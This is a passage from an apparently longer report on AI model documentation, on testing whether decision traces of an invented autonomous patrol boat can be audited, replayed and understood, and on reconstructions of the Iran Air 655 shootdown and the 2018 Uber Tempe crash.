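Many model cards leave out what an outsider most needs. In *Model Hubs and Beyond*, Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues (2025) had four people check the cards of 500 models against the 39 items in Hugging Face's template. The models all did sentiment analysis, classifying text as positive, negative or neutral. About 68% of the cards gave no information about the training data, 96% gave none about bias, risks and limitations, and 99% gave none about unsuitable uses. For 23% of the models, the reader could not work out what the outputs meant, because the model returned something like "Label 0" that the card didn't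 explain.

Other samples look better. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found that about 60% of 100 cards from a wider range of models listed unsuitable uses. *Learning From the Best* (2026) found that 12 of 18 popular cards covered intended use, limitations, risks or misuse. Chae and colleagues checked the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) in January 2026. They found that 99.6% had a card and 75.2% had safety-specific content.

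But *Learning From the Best* and Chae and colleagues both searched for keywords, which can't distinguish a measured weakness from a disclaimer. Chae and colleagues report that safety sections often use phrases such as "may generate harmful content" without describing how the model was tested or when it failed. The three-quarters figure is therefore probably too high.

Data seems to be better documented than models. *AdaQE-CG* (2026) found that data cards, which are similar to datasheets, were substantially more complete than model cards, mainly because they described the data's structure and collection well. The data cards were still weak on limitations, privacy and legal questions.

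Readers often cannot check the test results that developers publish. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) examined 50,461 reported results, and 96.5% lacked at least one detail needed to reproduce them. Of the pairs of model and test it covered, 98.2% had scores from only one party. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that system cards frequently mention outside evaluators only in general terms, with little about the methods used.

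Kadasi and colleagues also claim that 88% of model authors overstated their models' performance, but their comparison doesn't establish that. Few authors had said which data they tested on, so the researchers ran the models on standard datasets. Of the models with a published score, 88% scored lower than published. A model can do worse on unfamiliar data even if its author reported the original score honestly. The result is better used as a warning that a score from one setting may not hold in another. For example, a boat that detects 97% of wooden boats in one harbour might detect fewer in the next.

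The broadest measure of the companies themselves is an annual index of how much they disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of large general-purpose models on 100 indicators. The average score was 40.69. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. Such overlap can let a model score well on a test simply because it has seen the answers.

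The average had been 58 in 2024, but that comparison exaggerates the decline. The 2025 edition was the first to change the indicators, as Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* points out, and it scored some companies for the first time. Still, some companies did stop disclosing information they had disclosed before. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

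These studies cover public documents, mostly for civilian models, and a navy can demand more information in a contract. But if the boat's supplier built its component on a downloaded model, whatever is missing from that model's card will also be missing from the navy's file. Chae and colleagues call this a "hidden heritage" problem, because later users can't tell which of a model's behaviors came from earlier systems.

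### Whether anyone uses them

Much less is known about whether people read these documents and act on them. *MetaGAI* (2026) reports that the interactive model cards studied by Crisan and colleagues (2022) gave users better support in understanding a model's behaviour. This is encouraging for readers outside the design team, although understanding a card does not guarantee that they will act on it.

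Download counts are only indirect evidence. Kadasi and colleagues found that models with fuller cards tended to be more popular, with a rank correlation of about 0.62 (1 would mean the rankings matched exactly). Chae and colleagues found almost no relationship between downloads and the amount of governance language in a card.

Both results could be right. Kadasi and colleagues' 500 models ranged from heavily used to hardly downloaded, and people rarely write a long card for a model they have abandoned. Chae and colleagues looked only at very popular models, where the developer's habits made more difference than popularity. Neither study's download counts show that anyone read the cards. Kadasi and colleagues add that popularity might lead authors to write better cards, rather than better cards making models popular.

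### When documentation becomes a formality

Critics say people fill in these documents because they have to, and that nobody learns anything from them. *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* cites earlier findings that such documents are often inconsistent, incomplete and without a clear purpose or incentive. The short answers on the Defense Innovation Unit's worksheets fit that description. So would a line in the invented boat's manual saying "performance may degrade in adverse weather", which is true but doesn't help the operator decide whether to slow down.

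Part of the cause may be how organisations justify the work. The *Responsible AI Toolkit* says its records will help a project under scrutiny demonstrate its diligence quickly, so that its owners can concentrate on the mission. That is a fair benefit, but a team that writes mainly for this purpose has good reason to complete every box and little reason to record an awkward test result. The Defense Innovation Unit wants vendors to be able to report weaknesses without legal or contractual penalties, which would reduce the temptation to leave such results out.

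On the other side, the unit noticed that companies with a good grasp of responsible AI tended to perform better overall. But it gives no figures, there were only 11 vendors, and a competent company would probably do well at both, so the documents may not be the reason.

Three practices should make it harder to treat documentation as a formality.

Under version control, the organisation keeps every edition of a document, records who changed what, and ties each edition to a software version. All four texts about the invented boat could take their detection figures from one controlled file. The navy could then refuse to install model 8 until testers had confirmed or replaced the 97% and 81% figures. Without these controls, the engineer's page might be up to date while the operator's still described model 7.

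**Named owners.** Each document needs someone to answer questions about it and correct it. Hugging Face's template makes naming a card's authors optional. The Department of Defense's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, part of the toolkit, includes a question about whether a project has a single authoritative speaker. The Defense Innovation Unit found that projects tended to work best when a technical expert took charge of the worksheets and the program manager coordinated. Military staff change posts often, so the document should name the post as well as the person.

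An operator who did not help write the manual can test it by reading the page on rain and saying what he would do if the screen were empty in a downpour. If he says he would carry on at 10 knots, the page has failed, even if every number on it is correct. Engineers reviewing each other's drafts would probably miss this, because they already know what an empty screen means. The toolkit calls for input from operational users throughout a project and includes a question about how teams will measure users' understanding.

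None of the studies described here compared projects that followed these practices with projects that didn't. The case for version control is the strongest because it prevents people from reading the wrong card for the software that was running, a specific mistake that is easy to check for. Named owners and reader reviews take more staff time, and an organisation can turn both into formalities by naming someone who has no time for the job or by accepting a signature as a review.

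Software may soon write many of these documents. *MetaGAI* and *AdaQE-CG* both deal with generating model cards and data cards automatically. A program could copy version numbers and test results more reliably than a tired engineer, but it would have no results to copy for a trial that was never run. If the boat hasn't been tested at night, the card should say "not tested", and the owner should check that the program hasn't put a plausible but unsupported statement there instead.

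## Testing whether the trace works and is understood

The navy that owns the invented patrol boat now has a recorder, a set of documents, and a contract under which an outside investigator must be able to recover all six links. It still doesn't know whether anyone can use them to follow a decision. It can find out with five tests, in this order:

1. Audit the links for gaps.
2. Replay recorded decisions.
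3. Plant a known fault and see whether an outside team finds it.
4. Check that explanations are faithful.
5. Test the intended readers.

The tests that take less effort come first because a failure there can make the later ones pointless. For example, a week spent teaching lawyers to read a trace file would be wasted if half the thresholds were missing from it.

### Auditing the links for gaps

An audit starts by counting the entries. The invented boat writes ten decision entries a second, so a 72-hour patrol should produce 2,592,000. If the file contains only 2,590,000, then 2,000 entries are missing, which is 200 seconds of the patrol. Gaps of a single entry hardly matter, because the next entry is only a tenth of a second away. But if all the missing entries are in one block, the boat travelled about a kilometre at 10 knots without a record, more than three times the length of its approach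 to the skiff. Auditors should report the longest gap as well as the total number of missing entries.

A program can also check every entry for missing fields, images that no longer exist, and software files whose hash doesn't match the version number. Auditors then compare the trace with the testers' independent evidence. If a bug made the boat record a threshold of 0.80 in every entry, the trace would have no gaps, and only a tester who had set the threshold to 0.60 would notice the error.

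An audit can show that the records are complete and agree with outside evidence, but not that the designers chose the right things to record. If they never provided a field for the radar's sensitivity, for example, the audit won't reveal the omission, because no field is empty.

### How many decisions to check

A program can audit millions of entries, but a human investigator has to reconstruct decisions one at a time. Suppose she tries *n* decisions, chosen at random, and succeeds with all of them. If her true success rate were *p*, the chance of that would be *p*ⁿ. To support a rate of *p* with confidence *C*, she needs enough cases to make such a clean result unlikely at that rate:

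*p*ⁿ ≤ 1 − *C*, so *n* ≥ ln(1 − *C*) ÷ ln *p*.

For a 95% success rate with 95% confidence, ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.95 is about 58.4, so she needs 59 cases. For a 99% success rate, the result is about 298.1, so she needs 299. In the first calculation, 95% confidence means that if the true success rate were only 95%, all 59 cases would succeed less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the boat complies.

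If the plan allows one failure, the formula has to include the chance of exactly one:

*p*ⁿ + *n*(1 − *p*)*p*ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 1 − *C*.

For a 95% success rate, the smallest number that satisfies this is 93.

The larger test is fairer to a good supplier. If the true rate were 99%, the supplier would fail the 59-case test about 45% of the time, because a single bad record is enough to fail it, but would fail the 93-case test about 24% of the time. The navy has to choose between the two plans in advance. If it runs 59 cases, finds one failure and only then extends the test to 93, a boat with a true rate of 95% has about a 7.5% chance of passing instead of 5%.

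The arithmetic also depends on these assumptions:

- Every decision has the same chance of entering the sample. If testers draw from the boat's own log, they can't draw a decision that the boat failed to log, so they need an independent list of contacts.
- One result doesn't make another more likely. Eight decisions about the same skiff may all fail because of one missing video file, so they count for less than eight separate cases.
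- Each case clearly succeeds or fails, under tolerances that everyone agreed beforehand.
- The sample matches the claim. The invented boat's contract sets a separate 95% rate for close passes, and 59 decisions from the whole patrol might include only two or three of those. Close passes need 59 cases of their own.

Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018) warn in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, a paper from the Institute for Defense Analyses, that random sampling can't establish how an autonomous system will decide in general. Nobody is likely to know how often each combination of surroundings, mission and internal state will occur. Sampling is also impractical for confirming very low failure rates. According to the paper, the military fields explosives after analysis has put the chance of a catastrophic failure below one in a million. By the formula above, testers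 would need about 3 million trials without a failure to support that figure by testing alone.

### Replaying recorded decisions

If a replay produces the same decision the invented boat made, the record probably contains everything that mattered to that decision. If the boat held course but turns away in the replay, the recorder missed something that influenced it. Replay can therefore reveal the missing radar field that the audit couldn't find.

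Testers should compare the scores as well as the actions. If the boat holds course in 90% of its decisions, a broken replay that always produced "hold course" would match 90% of the time.

Some software makes random choices, for example when a route planner picks between two equally good paths. Engineers can reproduce these choices by saving the seed, the number from which the program generates its random values, and using it again when they rerun the program.

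Timing is harder to reproduce. Several programs run at once on the boat, and the order in which their messages arrive can depend on how busy the processor is. If the radar report arrived just before the camera report on the night but just after it in the replay, the software might merge the two contacts differently. Even simple addition can depend on order, because computers round their results. In a common number format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. Graphics processors may add thousands of numbers in a different order on each run. The resulting differences are usually harmless, but they can move a score across a threshold it was already very close to.

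A tracking program also depends on earlier inputs, so a replay that starts at 02:40 with an empty memory may not reproduce the decision. The recorder can save the program's internal state at intervals, along with the order in which messages arrived.

If an exact match is still impossible, testers can run the replay many times. Suppose the invented boat's software holds course in 188 of 200 runs and calls the operator in the other 12. Holding course that night was therefore typical of the software. If it holds course in only three runs, either something rare happened or the record is missing an input, and testers can't tell which from the replay alone.

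Replay also becomes unreliable once the decision changes. With the threshold at 0.80, the system would call the operator during replay, but the later frames were recorded from a boat that held course. Porter and colleagues describe the same problem with a drone that can move to get a better view of an unclear object. The recording contains only the view from where the drone went. Testers need a simulator to find out what would have happened next.

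Even a perfect replay says nothing about whether the decision was a good one. It repeats a mistake as faithfully as a correct choice.

### Planting a fault for an outside team to find

An audit and a replay test the files, but investigators also have to be able to work out from them what went wrong. Testers can check this by deliberately causing a fault and giving the records to an outside team that doesn't know what they did. The Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems recommends a test interface that lets testers alter sensor readings, inject software faults and override control algorithms, which is most of what such a trial needs.

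For the invented boat, testers could plant one fault for each link.

| Planted fault | Link that should reveal it |
|---|---|
| Grease on the camera lens | Sensor input |
| Swapped names for the "vessel" and "debris" scores | What the system took the object to be |
| A threshold changed from a technician's laptop | Settings and human orders in force |
| Model 6 loaded under model 7's file name | Software and model version |
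| "Turn away" removed from the available actions | Options weighed and option chosen |
| A rudder that sticks at 5 degrees | Action carried out |

Some of the files should come from patrols with no planted fault, because a team that always expects a fault will probably report one even when there is none. The team should get credit only for naming the right cause within the time limit. Otherwise, a vague answer such as "something was wrong with the recognition software" might pass in half the cases.

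Sparrow and colleagues explain why this is difficult without internal records. Suppose a radar system should alert its operator to threats, but he keeps missing one type. Five different failures would look the same from outside: the radar might not detect the threat, the software might misclassify it, the software might classify it correctly but not issue an alert, the alert might be poorly presented, or the operator might not notice it.

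To tell bad perception from bad reasoning, investigators need a readable record of the software's picture of its surroundings and a definition of what that picture should have been. Sparrow and colleagues distinguish an incorrect picture from an incomplete one. A vehicle that measures its wheels' grip might record only correct values and still brake badly on ice because it has no temperature sensor. At least one planted fault should therefore be an omission, such as a patrol on which the boat receives no warning of a fishing fleet that the shore office knows about.

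If an outside team finds the planted faults, the records are good enough to diagnose faults of those kinds. The trial can't show that the records would reveal a fault nobody thought to plant. Real mishaps often have several causes, as the near miss with the skiff did, so testers should sometimes plant two faults together.

### Checking that explanations are faithful

If the invented boat's screen shows "debris: low in the water, no lights", testers need to know whether those two features affected the score. They can change one feature at a time in the recorded camera frame and rerun the recognition component.

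Like the paraphrases in the driving experiments, each edit needs a comparison edit of about the same size that shouldn't matter.

| Edit to the 02:40 frame | New debris score | Fall from 0.66 |
|---|---|---|
| Add a light to the skiff | 0.63 | 0.03 |
| Add the same light to open water | 0.64 | 0.02 |
| Raise the skiff's sides | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Enlarge a wave by the same area | 0.62 | 0.04 |

In these invented results, raising the sides lowered the score by 0.27 more than its comparison edit did, so "low in the water" looks like a cause. Adding the light made a difference of only 0.01, so the "no lights" part of the explanation is plausible but probably wrong, at least for this frame. An operator who believed it might assume that the boat would recognise any skiff with a lantern.

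The test can mislead because an edited picture may look unlike anything in the component's training data, so the score might fall just because the picture is strange. Two features can also be redundant, in which case removing either one barely changes the score even though the component uses both. Testers should repeat the check on many scenes and also try features that the explanation left out, such as the colour of the hull. Passing shows that the stated reasons had an effect in the scenes tested, but it doesn't prove that the explanation is complete or that it will be faithful in untested conditions such as fog.

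### Obtaining a model of how the system decides

A trace accounts for one decision, but operators and commanders also need to predict the next one, and no test can cover every situation. Porter and colleagues argue that testers should therefore obtain a decision model, which describes what information changes the system's choices and how. Testers then verify, validate and accredit that model before relying on it.

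How testers learn what drives a system's decisions depends on its design. They can read the code for the invented boat's written rules, but for the learned component they have to feed in many systematically varied pictures and work out which features change the output. Because the boat combines the two, Porter and colleagues would test the parts separately and then together. Testers could give the rules made-up scores to confirm that a score of 0.66 against a threshold of 0.60 produces "hold course", then connect the recognition component and feed in pictures. Testing the parts together matters because an error in one can grow as it passes through the next.

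At this stage, a quick review can eliminate obvious failures. In an example from Porter and colleagues, testers discover that a driverless car finds the edge of the road by its painted lines. Anyone can then predict, without a track test, that the car will fail on gravel. Likewise, if testers found that the invented boat's component recognised vessels by their lights, an experienced sailor could quickly reject it.

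To **verify** the model, testers use it to predict what the system will do, then compare the predictions with what the system actually does. To **validate** it, they repeat the comparison in increasingly realistic conditions, usually moving from simulation to live trials. An official can then **accredit** the model, or accept it for a stated purpose. Testers should expect to revise the model several times.

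Porter and colleagues advise testers to look for behaviour they failed to predict, as well as bad behaviour. Suppose the model predicts that the invented boat will mistake an unlit raft for debris, but the boat turns away. The outcome is good, but it still shows that the model is wrong. Commanders can plan around a known weakness, but not around a boat whose successes nobody understands.

The method is circular for learned components. A simulator has to reproduce whatever the component relies on, but testers don't know what that is until they have the decision model. Porter and colleagues suggest working up gradually, using simulation to justify limited live trials and then using those trials to correct both the simulator and the model. They admitted in 2020 that the techniques for learned components were immature and needed a lot of time, data and expertise. For a small boat project, a full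 decision model of the recognition component may not be feasible, but a rough one covering light, distance, weather and size of craft would still be useful.

Testers need to know whether a system decides well, not only how it decides. A mission can fail even when the system makes the best available choice, so Porter and colleagues recommend measuring progress along the way, as an American football coach judges a play by the yards gained as well as the final score. They also want experts to judge the reasons behind the goals a system sets for itself. To test recognition, testers need an independent record of what was there, and they have to weight errors by their seriousness, because mistaking a skiff for debris is far worse than mistaking a yacht for a ferry.

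Sparrow and colleagues sort the shortcomings that testers find into three kinds: those that have to be endured because no available sensor can do better, those that are trade-offs, and those that can be fixed without making anything else worse. The invented boat's threshold is a trade-off, since a higher value means more calls about driftwood and fewer silent mistakes. Training the component on more moonless nights might be a fix without a trade-off. A commander who knows which kind of problem she has can decide whether to wait for a better boat or change the patrol.

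### Testing the intended readers

Porter and colleagues point out that different people need different decision models. A tester needs detail, while someone deployed in a conflict needs a simple version that is safe to act on. The navy can test whether operators have learned the simple version by asking them to predict what the boat will do.

In the test for the invented boat, each operator sees 12 scenes and chooses between "hold course", "turn away" and "call the operator". Each action is correct four times. The answers come from the boat's recorded behaviour and not from a designer's opinion of what it would do. Four of the scenes might be these:

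| Scene | What the boat did |
|---|---|
| Debris 0.66, vessel 0.31, threshold 0.60 | Held course |
| The same scores, threshold 0.80 | Called the operator |
| Vessel 0.83, debris 0.10, threshold 0.80 | Turned away |
| Heavy rain, with a wooden boat in the camera picture but no contact on the display | Held course |

Someone who guesses has a one-in-three chance of getting each scene right. The chance of getting exactly *k* right is C(12, *k*) × (1/3)ᵏ × (2/3)¹²⁻ᵏ, where C(12, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* scenes from 12. Adding the results for 8 through 12 gives the chance of getting at least eight right, which is 9,969 ÷ 531,441, or about 1.9%. With a pass mark of seven, a guesser would pass 6.6% of the time.

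A score of eight rules out most guessing, but it doesn't show that an operator understands the boat well enough. Suppose he always knows when the boat will call him but can't tell whether it will otherwise turn or hold course. If he gets four scenes right and tosses a coin for the other eight, he has about a 64% chance of passing without knowing when the boat will run over a skiff. The navy should add a second condition, such as a correct answer in every scene where the boat holds course towards a vessel.

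The test can also show whether the manual helps. A randomly chosen half of the operators could read the page on thresholds and rain before the test, and the rest could read it afterwards. If both groups score nine, the page taught them nothing that the test measured. Testers should also ask "Would you step in?" about each scene, because an operator may predict the boat's action correctly and still trust the boat too much. They should set a time limit too, since an operator who needs three minutes to answer would have been too late at 02:40.

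Commanders need different test scenes. The invented harbour commander could read 12 patrol plans and choose "send as planned", "send with changes" or "do not send" for each. Testers would check her choices against the statement of limits. One plan might use a threshold of 0.60, and another might cross the fishing channel in heavy rain without an escort. She may consult the documents during the test, because she would have them in real life.

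A test for lawyers could consist of a decision file and 12 claims about it. The lawyers decide whether the file supports each claim, contradicts it or can't settle it. The file from 02:40 supports "the threshold had been 0.60 since midnight" and contradicts "the boat classified the object as a vessel". It can't settle "the operator would have turned the boat if it had called". Only four of the claims can't be settled, so a cautious lawyer who marks them all that way scores four out of 12.

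Both versions have three possible answers, so the 1.9% figure still applies. None of the three tests can show how people will behave when they are tired, frightened or under orders to hurry.

### Whether explanations improve decisions

Automation bias leads people to follow a machine's advice when it is wrong, or to miss a problem because the machine didn't raise an alarm, while algorithm aversion leads them to reject advice that is right. It can be hard to tell which error occurred, even decades later. Puscas blames the USS Vincennes disaster partly on the crew's overconfidence in the Aegis system, but *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) says that Aegis correctly identified the airliner and that the crew rejected its output. An experiment that measures only one of these errors could miss the other and make a bad display look good.

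The best direct evidence on how soldiers respond to explanations comes from *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution. The researchers built a close replica of an AI system used in military targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), participants were strongly averse to the algorithm, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Explanations reduced this aversion and led participants to evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully.

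The abstract gives no effect sizes, and lower aversion helps only when the recommendation is right. Study participants may also be more careful than people at work. Early press reports claimed that Israeli operators in Gaza had only seconds to approve targets, though Kahn and colleagues think those reports are probably wrong. Still, the experiment makes it harder to assume that soldiers will accept whatever a machine recommends.

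Civilian research gives more reason to worry that people will trust explanations too readily. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier findings that people tend to believe long written explanations if they seem plausible, without checking their accuracy or logic. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reports that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the machine's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone.

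Whether a study finds automation bias seems to depend heavily on who takes part. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of the bias in nine studies and none in four. Many of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies without the bias used experts on tasks that suited their work. Some studies with such experts and tasks did find the bias, but their evidence was much weaker. Results from online workers therefore probably exaggerate the danger for trained operators, although experts can show the bias too.

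More information doesn't always help. Sparrow and colleagues describe a 2012 experiment by Chen and Barnes in which participants guided a convoy of robots with help from a planning program called RoboLeader. One version only recommended a new route. A second also gave the reason, such as dense fog, and a third added when the information had arrived. People and program worked together most efficiently with the second version. With the third, participants had too much to process and became complacent. An investigator tracing a decision wants to know when the information arrived, but the boat can store that time without showing it on the operator's screen.

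These results are consistent with each other if explanations mostly make people more willing to accept advice. That would help the Israeli participants, who began by distrusting the algorithm, and harm people who already trust a machine too much. *Adjust for Trust* similarly hypothesizes that systems should offer supporting explanations only when a user's trust is low. This is plausible but would be risky on a weapon, because the software would have to estimate how much its operator trusted it.

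Kahn and colleagues studied reliance on advice but did not vary explanations. In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point identified aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of their wings and tails. They then received advice that the survey attributed to an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answers. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022.

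| AI advice in the easier rounds | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of all trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong advice, when the advice was wrong (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Rejected correct advice, as a share of all trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often. They were also better at the task, with 77% correct in practice against 52%, but the difference in following wrong advice remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, age, sex and knowledge of AI. The researchers suspect that military training explains it, but acknowledge that their design can't prove this.

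The third row may overstate aversion. According to the paper, the count covers only cases where the advice contradicted a person's first answer, but the 516 cadet trials nearly equal the total number of easier rounds with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 44% ≈ 519). If the count also includes rounds in which the advice agreed with a cadet's correct first answer, cadets who kept that answer would have been counted as rejecting correct advice.

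Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested, and in 4.6% when it described the adviser as still in testing. These descriptions didn't predict whether the advice was correct, because the researchers had randomized that. A sentence about testing in the invented boat's manual could similarly change how operators behave, so it should be true.

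Asking people how much they trust AI is a poor substitute for watching what they do. On a scale from 0 to 1, the cadets' average trust was 0.61 and the public's was 0.59, but the two groups behaved very differently. Lushenko (*AI, trust, and the war room*, 2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about what shapes their trust in AI for strategic decisions. Such surveys can help show whether officers will accept a system, but not whether they will catch its mistakes.

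The West Point experiment measured only what people did with advice they had received. The invented operator missed the skiff because the boat gave no alert, and the experiment couldn't measure what happens in that situation. The navy would have to test that itself by including scenes without alerts and seeing whether operators notice the danger in the camera picture.

The research suggests that explanations help most when people can check them easily, so the boat's display should show the camera picture beside the label "debris" and let the operator look for himself. *Trusting the Tool* also reports that people over-rely less on a machine if they have to make their own decision before seeing its recommendation. The operator may not have time for that on patrol, with under a minute to act, but instructors could use it in training by showing him the picture and asking what he sees before they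 reveal the boat's label.

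## Reconstructing a decision after an accident or a disputed strike

In a test, somebody knows the right answer. After a real accident nobody does, some of the records may already be gone, and the people who hold the rest may be worried about what they contain. An investigator can work through six steps:

1. Preserve the records.
2. Put every event on one timeline.
3. Recover the six links.
4. Replay the decision.
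5. Compare the result with what witnesses say.
6. Separate what the records prove from what people infer.

The investigator should preserve the evidence first, because ordinary use destroys it. Restarting the invented patrol boat could wipe its tracking program's memory, and a routine update could replace model 7. She should copy the recorder, the operator's console and the installed software before anyone touches them, and write down who held each copy and when. She should also take witness statements early and separately. If an operator watches the replay before giving his statement, it may change what he remembers of the night.

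To build one timeline from two logs, the investigator needs events that appear in both. Suppose the boat and its operator's console both logged the threshold change at midnight and the end of the shift at 04:00. The console was 12 seconds behind at the first event and 16 seconds behind at the second. If the drift was steady, the console was about 14.7 seconds behind at 02:40 (12 + 4 × 160/240). The original times should stay in the file beside the corrected ones, so that a critic can undo the correction.

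If one of the six links is missing, the investigator should write "missing". If the boat had lost its record of the threshold at 02:40, filling in 0.80 because the manual recommends it would hide one of the two causes. Replay then shows whether the links she has recovered are enough to reproduce the decision.

When a witness and a record disagree, investigators should not automatically favor either. The record may be the better guide to what happened, but testimony may be the only evidence of what people believed at the time. For the last step, it helps to mark each statement in the findings as recorded, calculated, testified or inferred. Most of the arguments in the cases below are about inferred statements.

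### Iran Air Flight 655

USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner on July 3, 1988, killing about 290 people, while it was also fighting small Iranian boats. The captain, not an autonomous system, made the decision, and he turned the firing key himself. But the ship's Aegis combat system had recorded what its sensors measured, what its screens displayed and which buttons the crew pressed, so investigators could compare these records with the crew's memories.

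Fogarty (1988), in *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight*, reports that the ship's data tapes went by hand to a Navy laboratory in Virginia under chain of custody, a documented account of who held them at each stage. Engineers there extracted a second-by-second history of the flight. The investigating team then fitted the crew's testimony into that timeline. The tapes contradicted the crew's accounts on three important points.

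| What the crew reported | What the investigation found from the recorded data |
|---|---|
| The aircraft was an F-14 fighter, because a military identification code had appeared | The airliner sent a civilian code. The military code appeared only once or twice, on a separate indicator, and may have come from another aircraft at the airfield |
| It was descending towards the ship and gaining speed | It climbed continuously after take-off, and the missiles hit it at 13,500 feet |
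| It had veered off its route into an attack profile | It stayed inside its airway, which was 20 nautical miles wide |

The airliner was in the air for seven minutes. The decision to fire came 20 to 30 seconds after the first report that the plane was descending.

These findings qualify Puscas's criticism of the ship's display, since the operators' consoles would have shown the aircraft climbing. The captain relied on large screens that could not show altitude in real time, so the display's main failing was that he had to depend on someone else to read it out. The findings also cast doubt on Kahn and colleagues' statement that Aegis identified the airliner correctly. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his review of the investigation that nobody had ever claimed Aegis could identify a type of aircraft. The crew had to decide what the aircraft was from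 the flight data, which Aegis measured accurately.

The tapes did not show why an officer reported that the aircraft was descending while his console showed it climbing. Fogarty asked a psychiatrist and a physiologist for help. One explanation they offered was "scenario fulfillment", in which someone convinced that an attack is coming unconsciously rejects evidence against it. General George Crist, the regional commander who had ordered the inquiry, favoured this explanation. Crowe wrote that the investigators had not managed to reconcile the reports with the data.

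The Naval History and Heritage Command's later account, *The Fog of War*, gives a more mechanical cause. The captain asked about the contact by its track number, 4474. By then the computer had matched the airliner to track 4131, a number from another American ship, USS Sides, and given 4474 to a US Navy jet. The crew answered that 4474 was descending, which was true of the jet.

This is a good example of why an identifier has to follow a contact through every merge and renumbering, though the reused number may not be the whole explanation. Crist describes an officer who repeated his warning at every opportunity and was reportedly yelling by the end. A wrong answer about the number could have started his belief and stress could have sustained it, but that sequence is an inference.

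The two senior reviewers had the same evidence but disagreed about how much the error affected the captain's thinking, which no recorder could have captured. Crist thought that the last report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Crowe thought it unlikely that this one report would have settled the matter, given everything else that worried the captain.

The American military held the tapes, supplied the engineers who could read them and appointed the investigator, Fogarty, who was on Crist's staff. Iran was best placed to supply the airliner's flight recorder, the wreckage and the passenger list. Fogarty requested them through diplomatic channels, but they were not available to him. His team had data from USS Sides, which supported the Vincennes tapes.

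The military controlled the investigation, but the result still embarrassed it. The Los Angeles Times article *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compared Crowe's first public statement with Fogarty's findings. Crowe had said that the aircraft was diving at more than 500 miles an hour outside its normal corridor, but Fogarty found that it was climbing inside the corridor at between 400 and 475 miles an hour. The ship's situation report had also described a descent. Anyone who has to speak publicly on the first day should therefore treat a unit's report as testimony until someone has checked it against the recorded data.

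### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, a test car driven by Uber's experimental software killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An employee sat behind the wheel to supervise the software. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent American agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The table is a shortened version of the board's. Lidar is a sensor that measures distance with laser light, and "other" in the table means an unknown object.

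| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path, and the car's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle, by radar | No predicted path; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other, by lidar | Static; not in the way |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Static; not in the way |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between static and moving along the left lane |
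| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Static; not in the way |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Moving along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; too late to steer around, and the software suppresses braking for one second |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Still in the path; an alert sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
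| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | The employee takes the steering wheel |

She braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The word "pedestrian" never appears in the third column. The design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time the label changed, the software also discarded the object's earlier positions, so it repeatedly lost the evidence that something was moving steadily across the road.

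When the sensors first detected the woman, the car was about 110 metres from the point of impact. From 44 mph, a car braking at the software's limit of 7 metres per second squared stops in about 28 metres, not counting the distance it travels before the brakes take hold. When the software recognised the emergency, the car was about 22 metres away and needed about 27 to stop. The sensors had detected her early enough for the car to stop, but it lost that time while the software changed its classification of her.

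Even this detailed record has a small gap, because a communication delay left it unclear whether the slowdown had begun before the employee took the wheel.

Uber provided the data and the sensor playback from which investigators built their timeline. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the factual report behind the table, lists three members of the group that examined the software: an NTSB investigator, an Uber chief of staff and a Volvo director. Including the makers is practical because they know what the fields mean, but it calls for a second source. Volvo had built the car, and its own control modules independently recorded the last few seconds. The two sets of data agreed on how the car had moved. Volvo's modules did not record how Uber's software classified the woman, so the classification column rests on Uber's data. There is no sign that the column is wrong, and if Uber had fabricated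 it, the record would probably have been more favorable to the company.

A separate camera recorded the employee. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the centre console. In the last three minutes she looked there 23 times. She looked down again six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. Her phone was outside the camera's view, so the video alone did not show what she was looking at.

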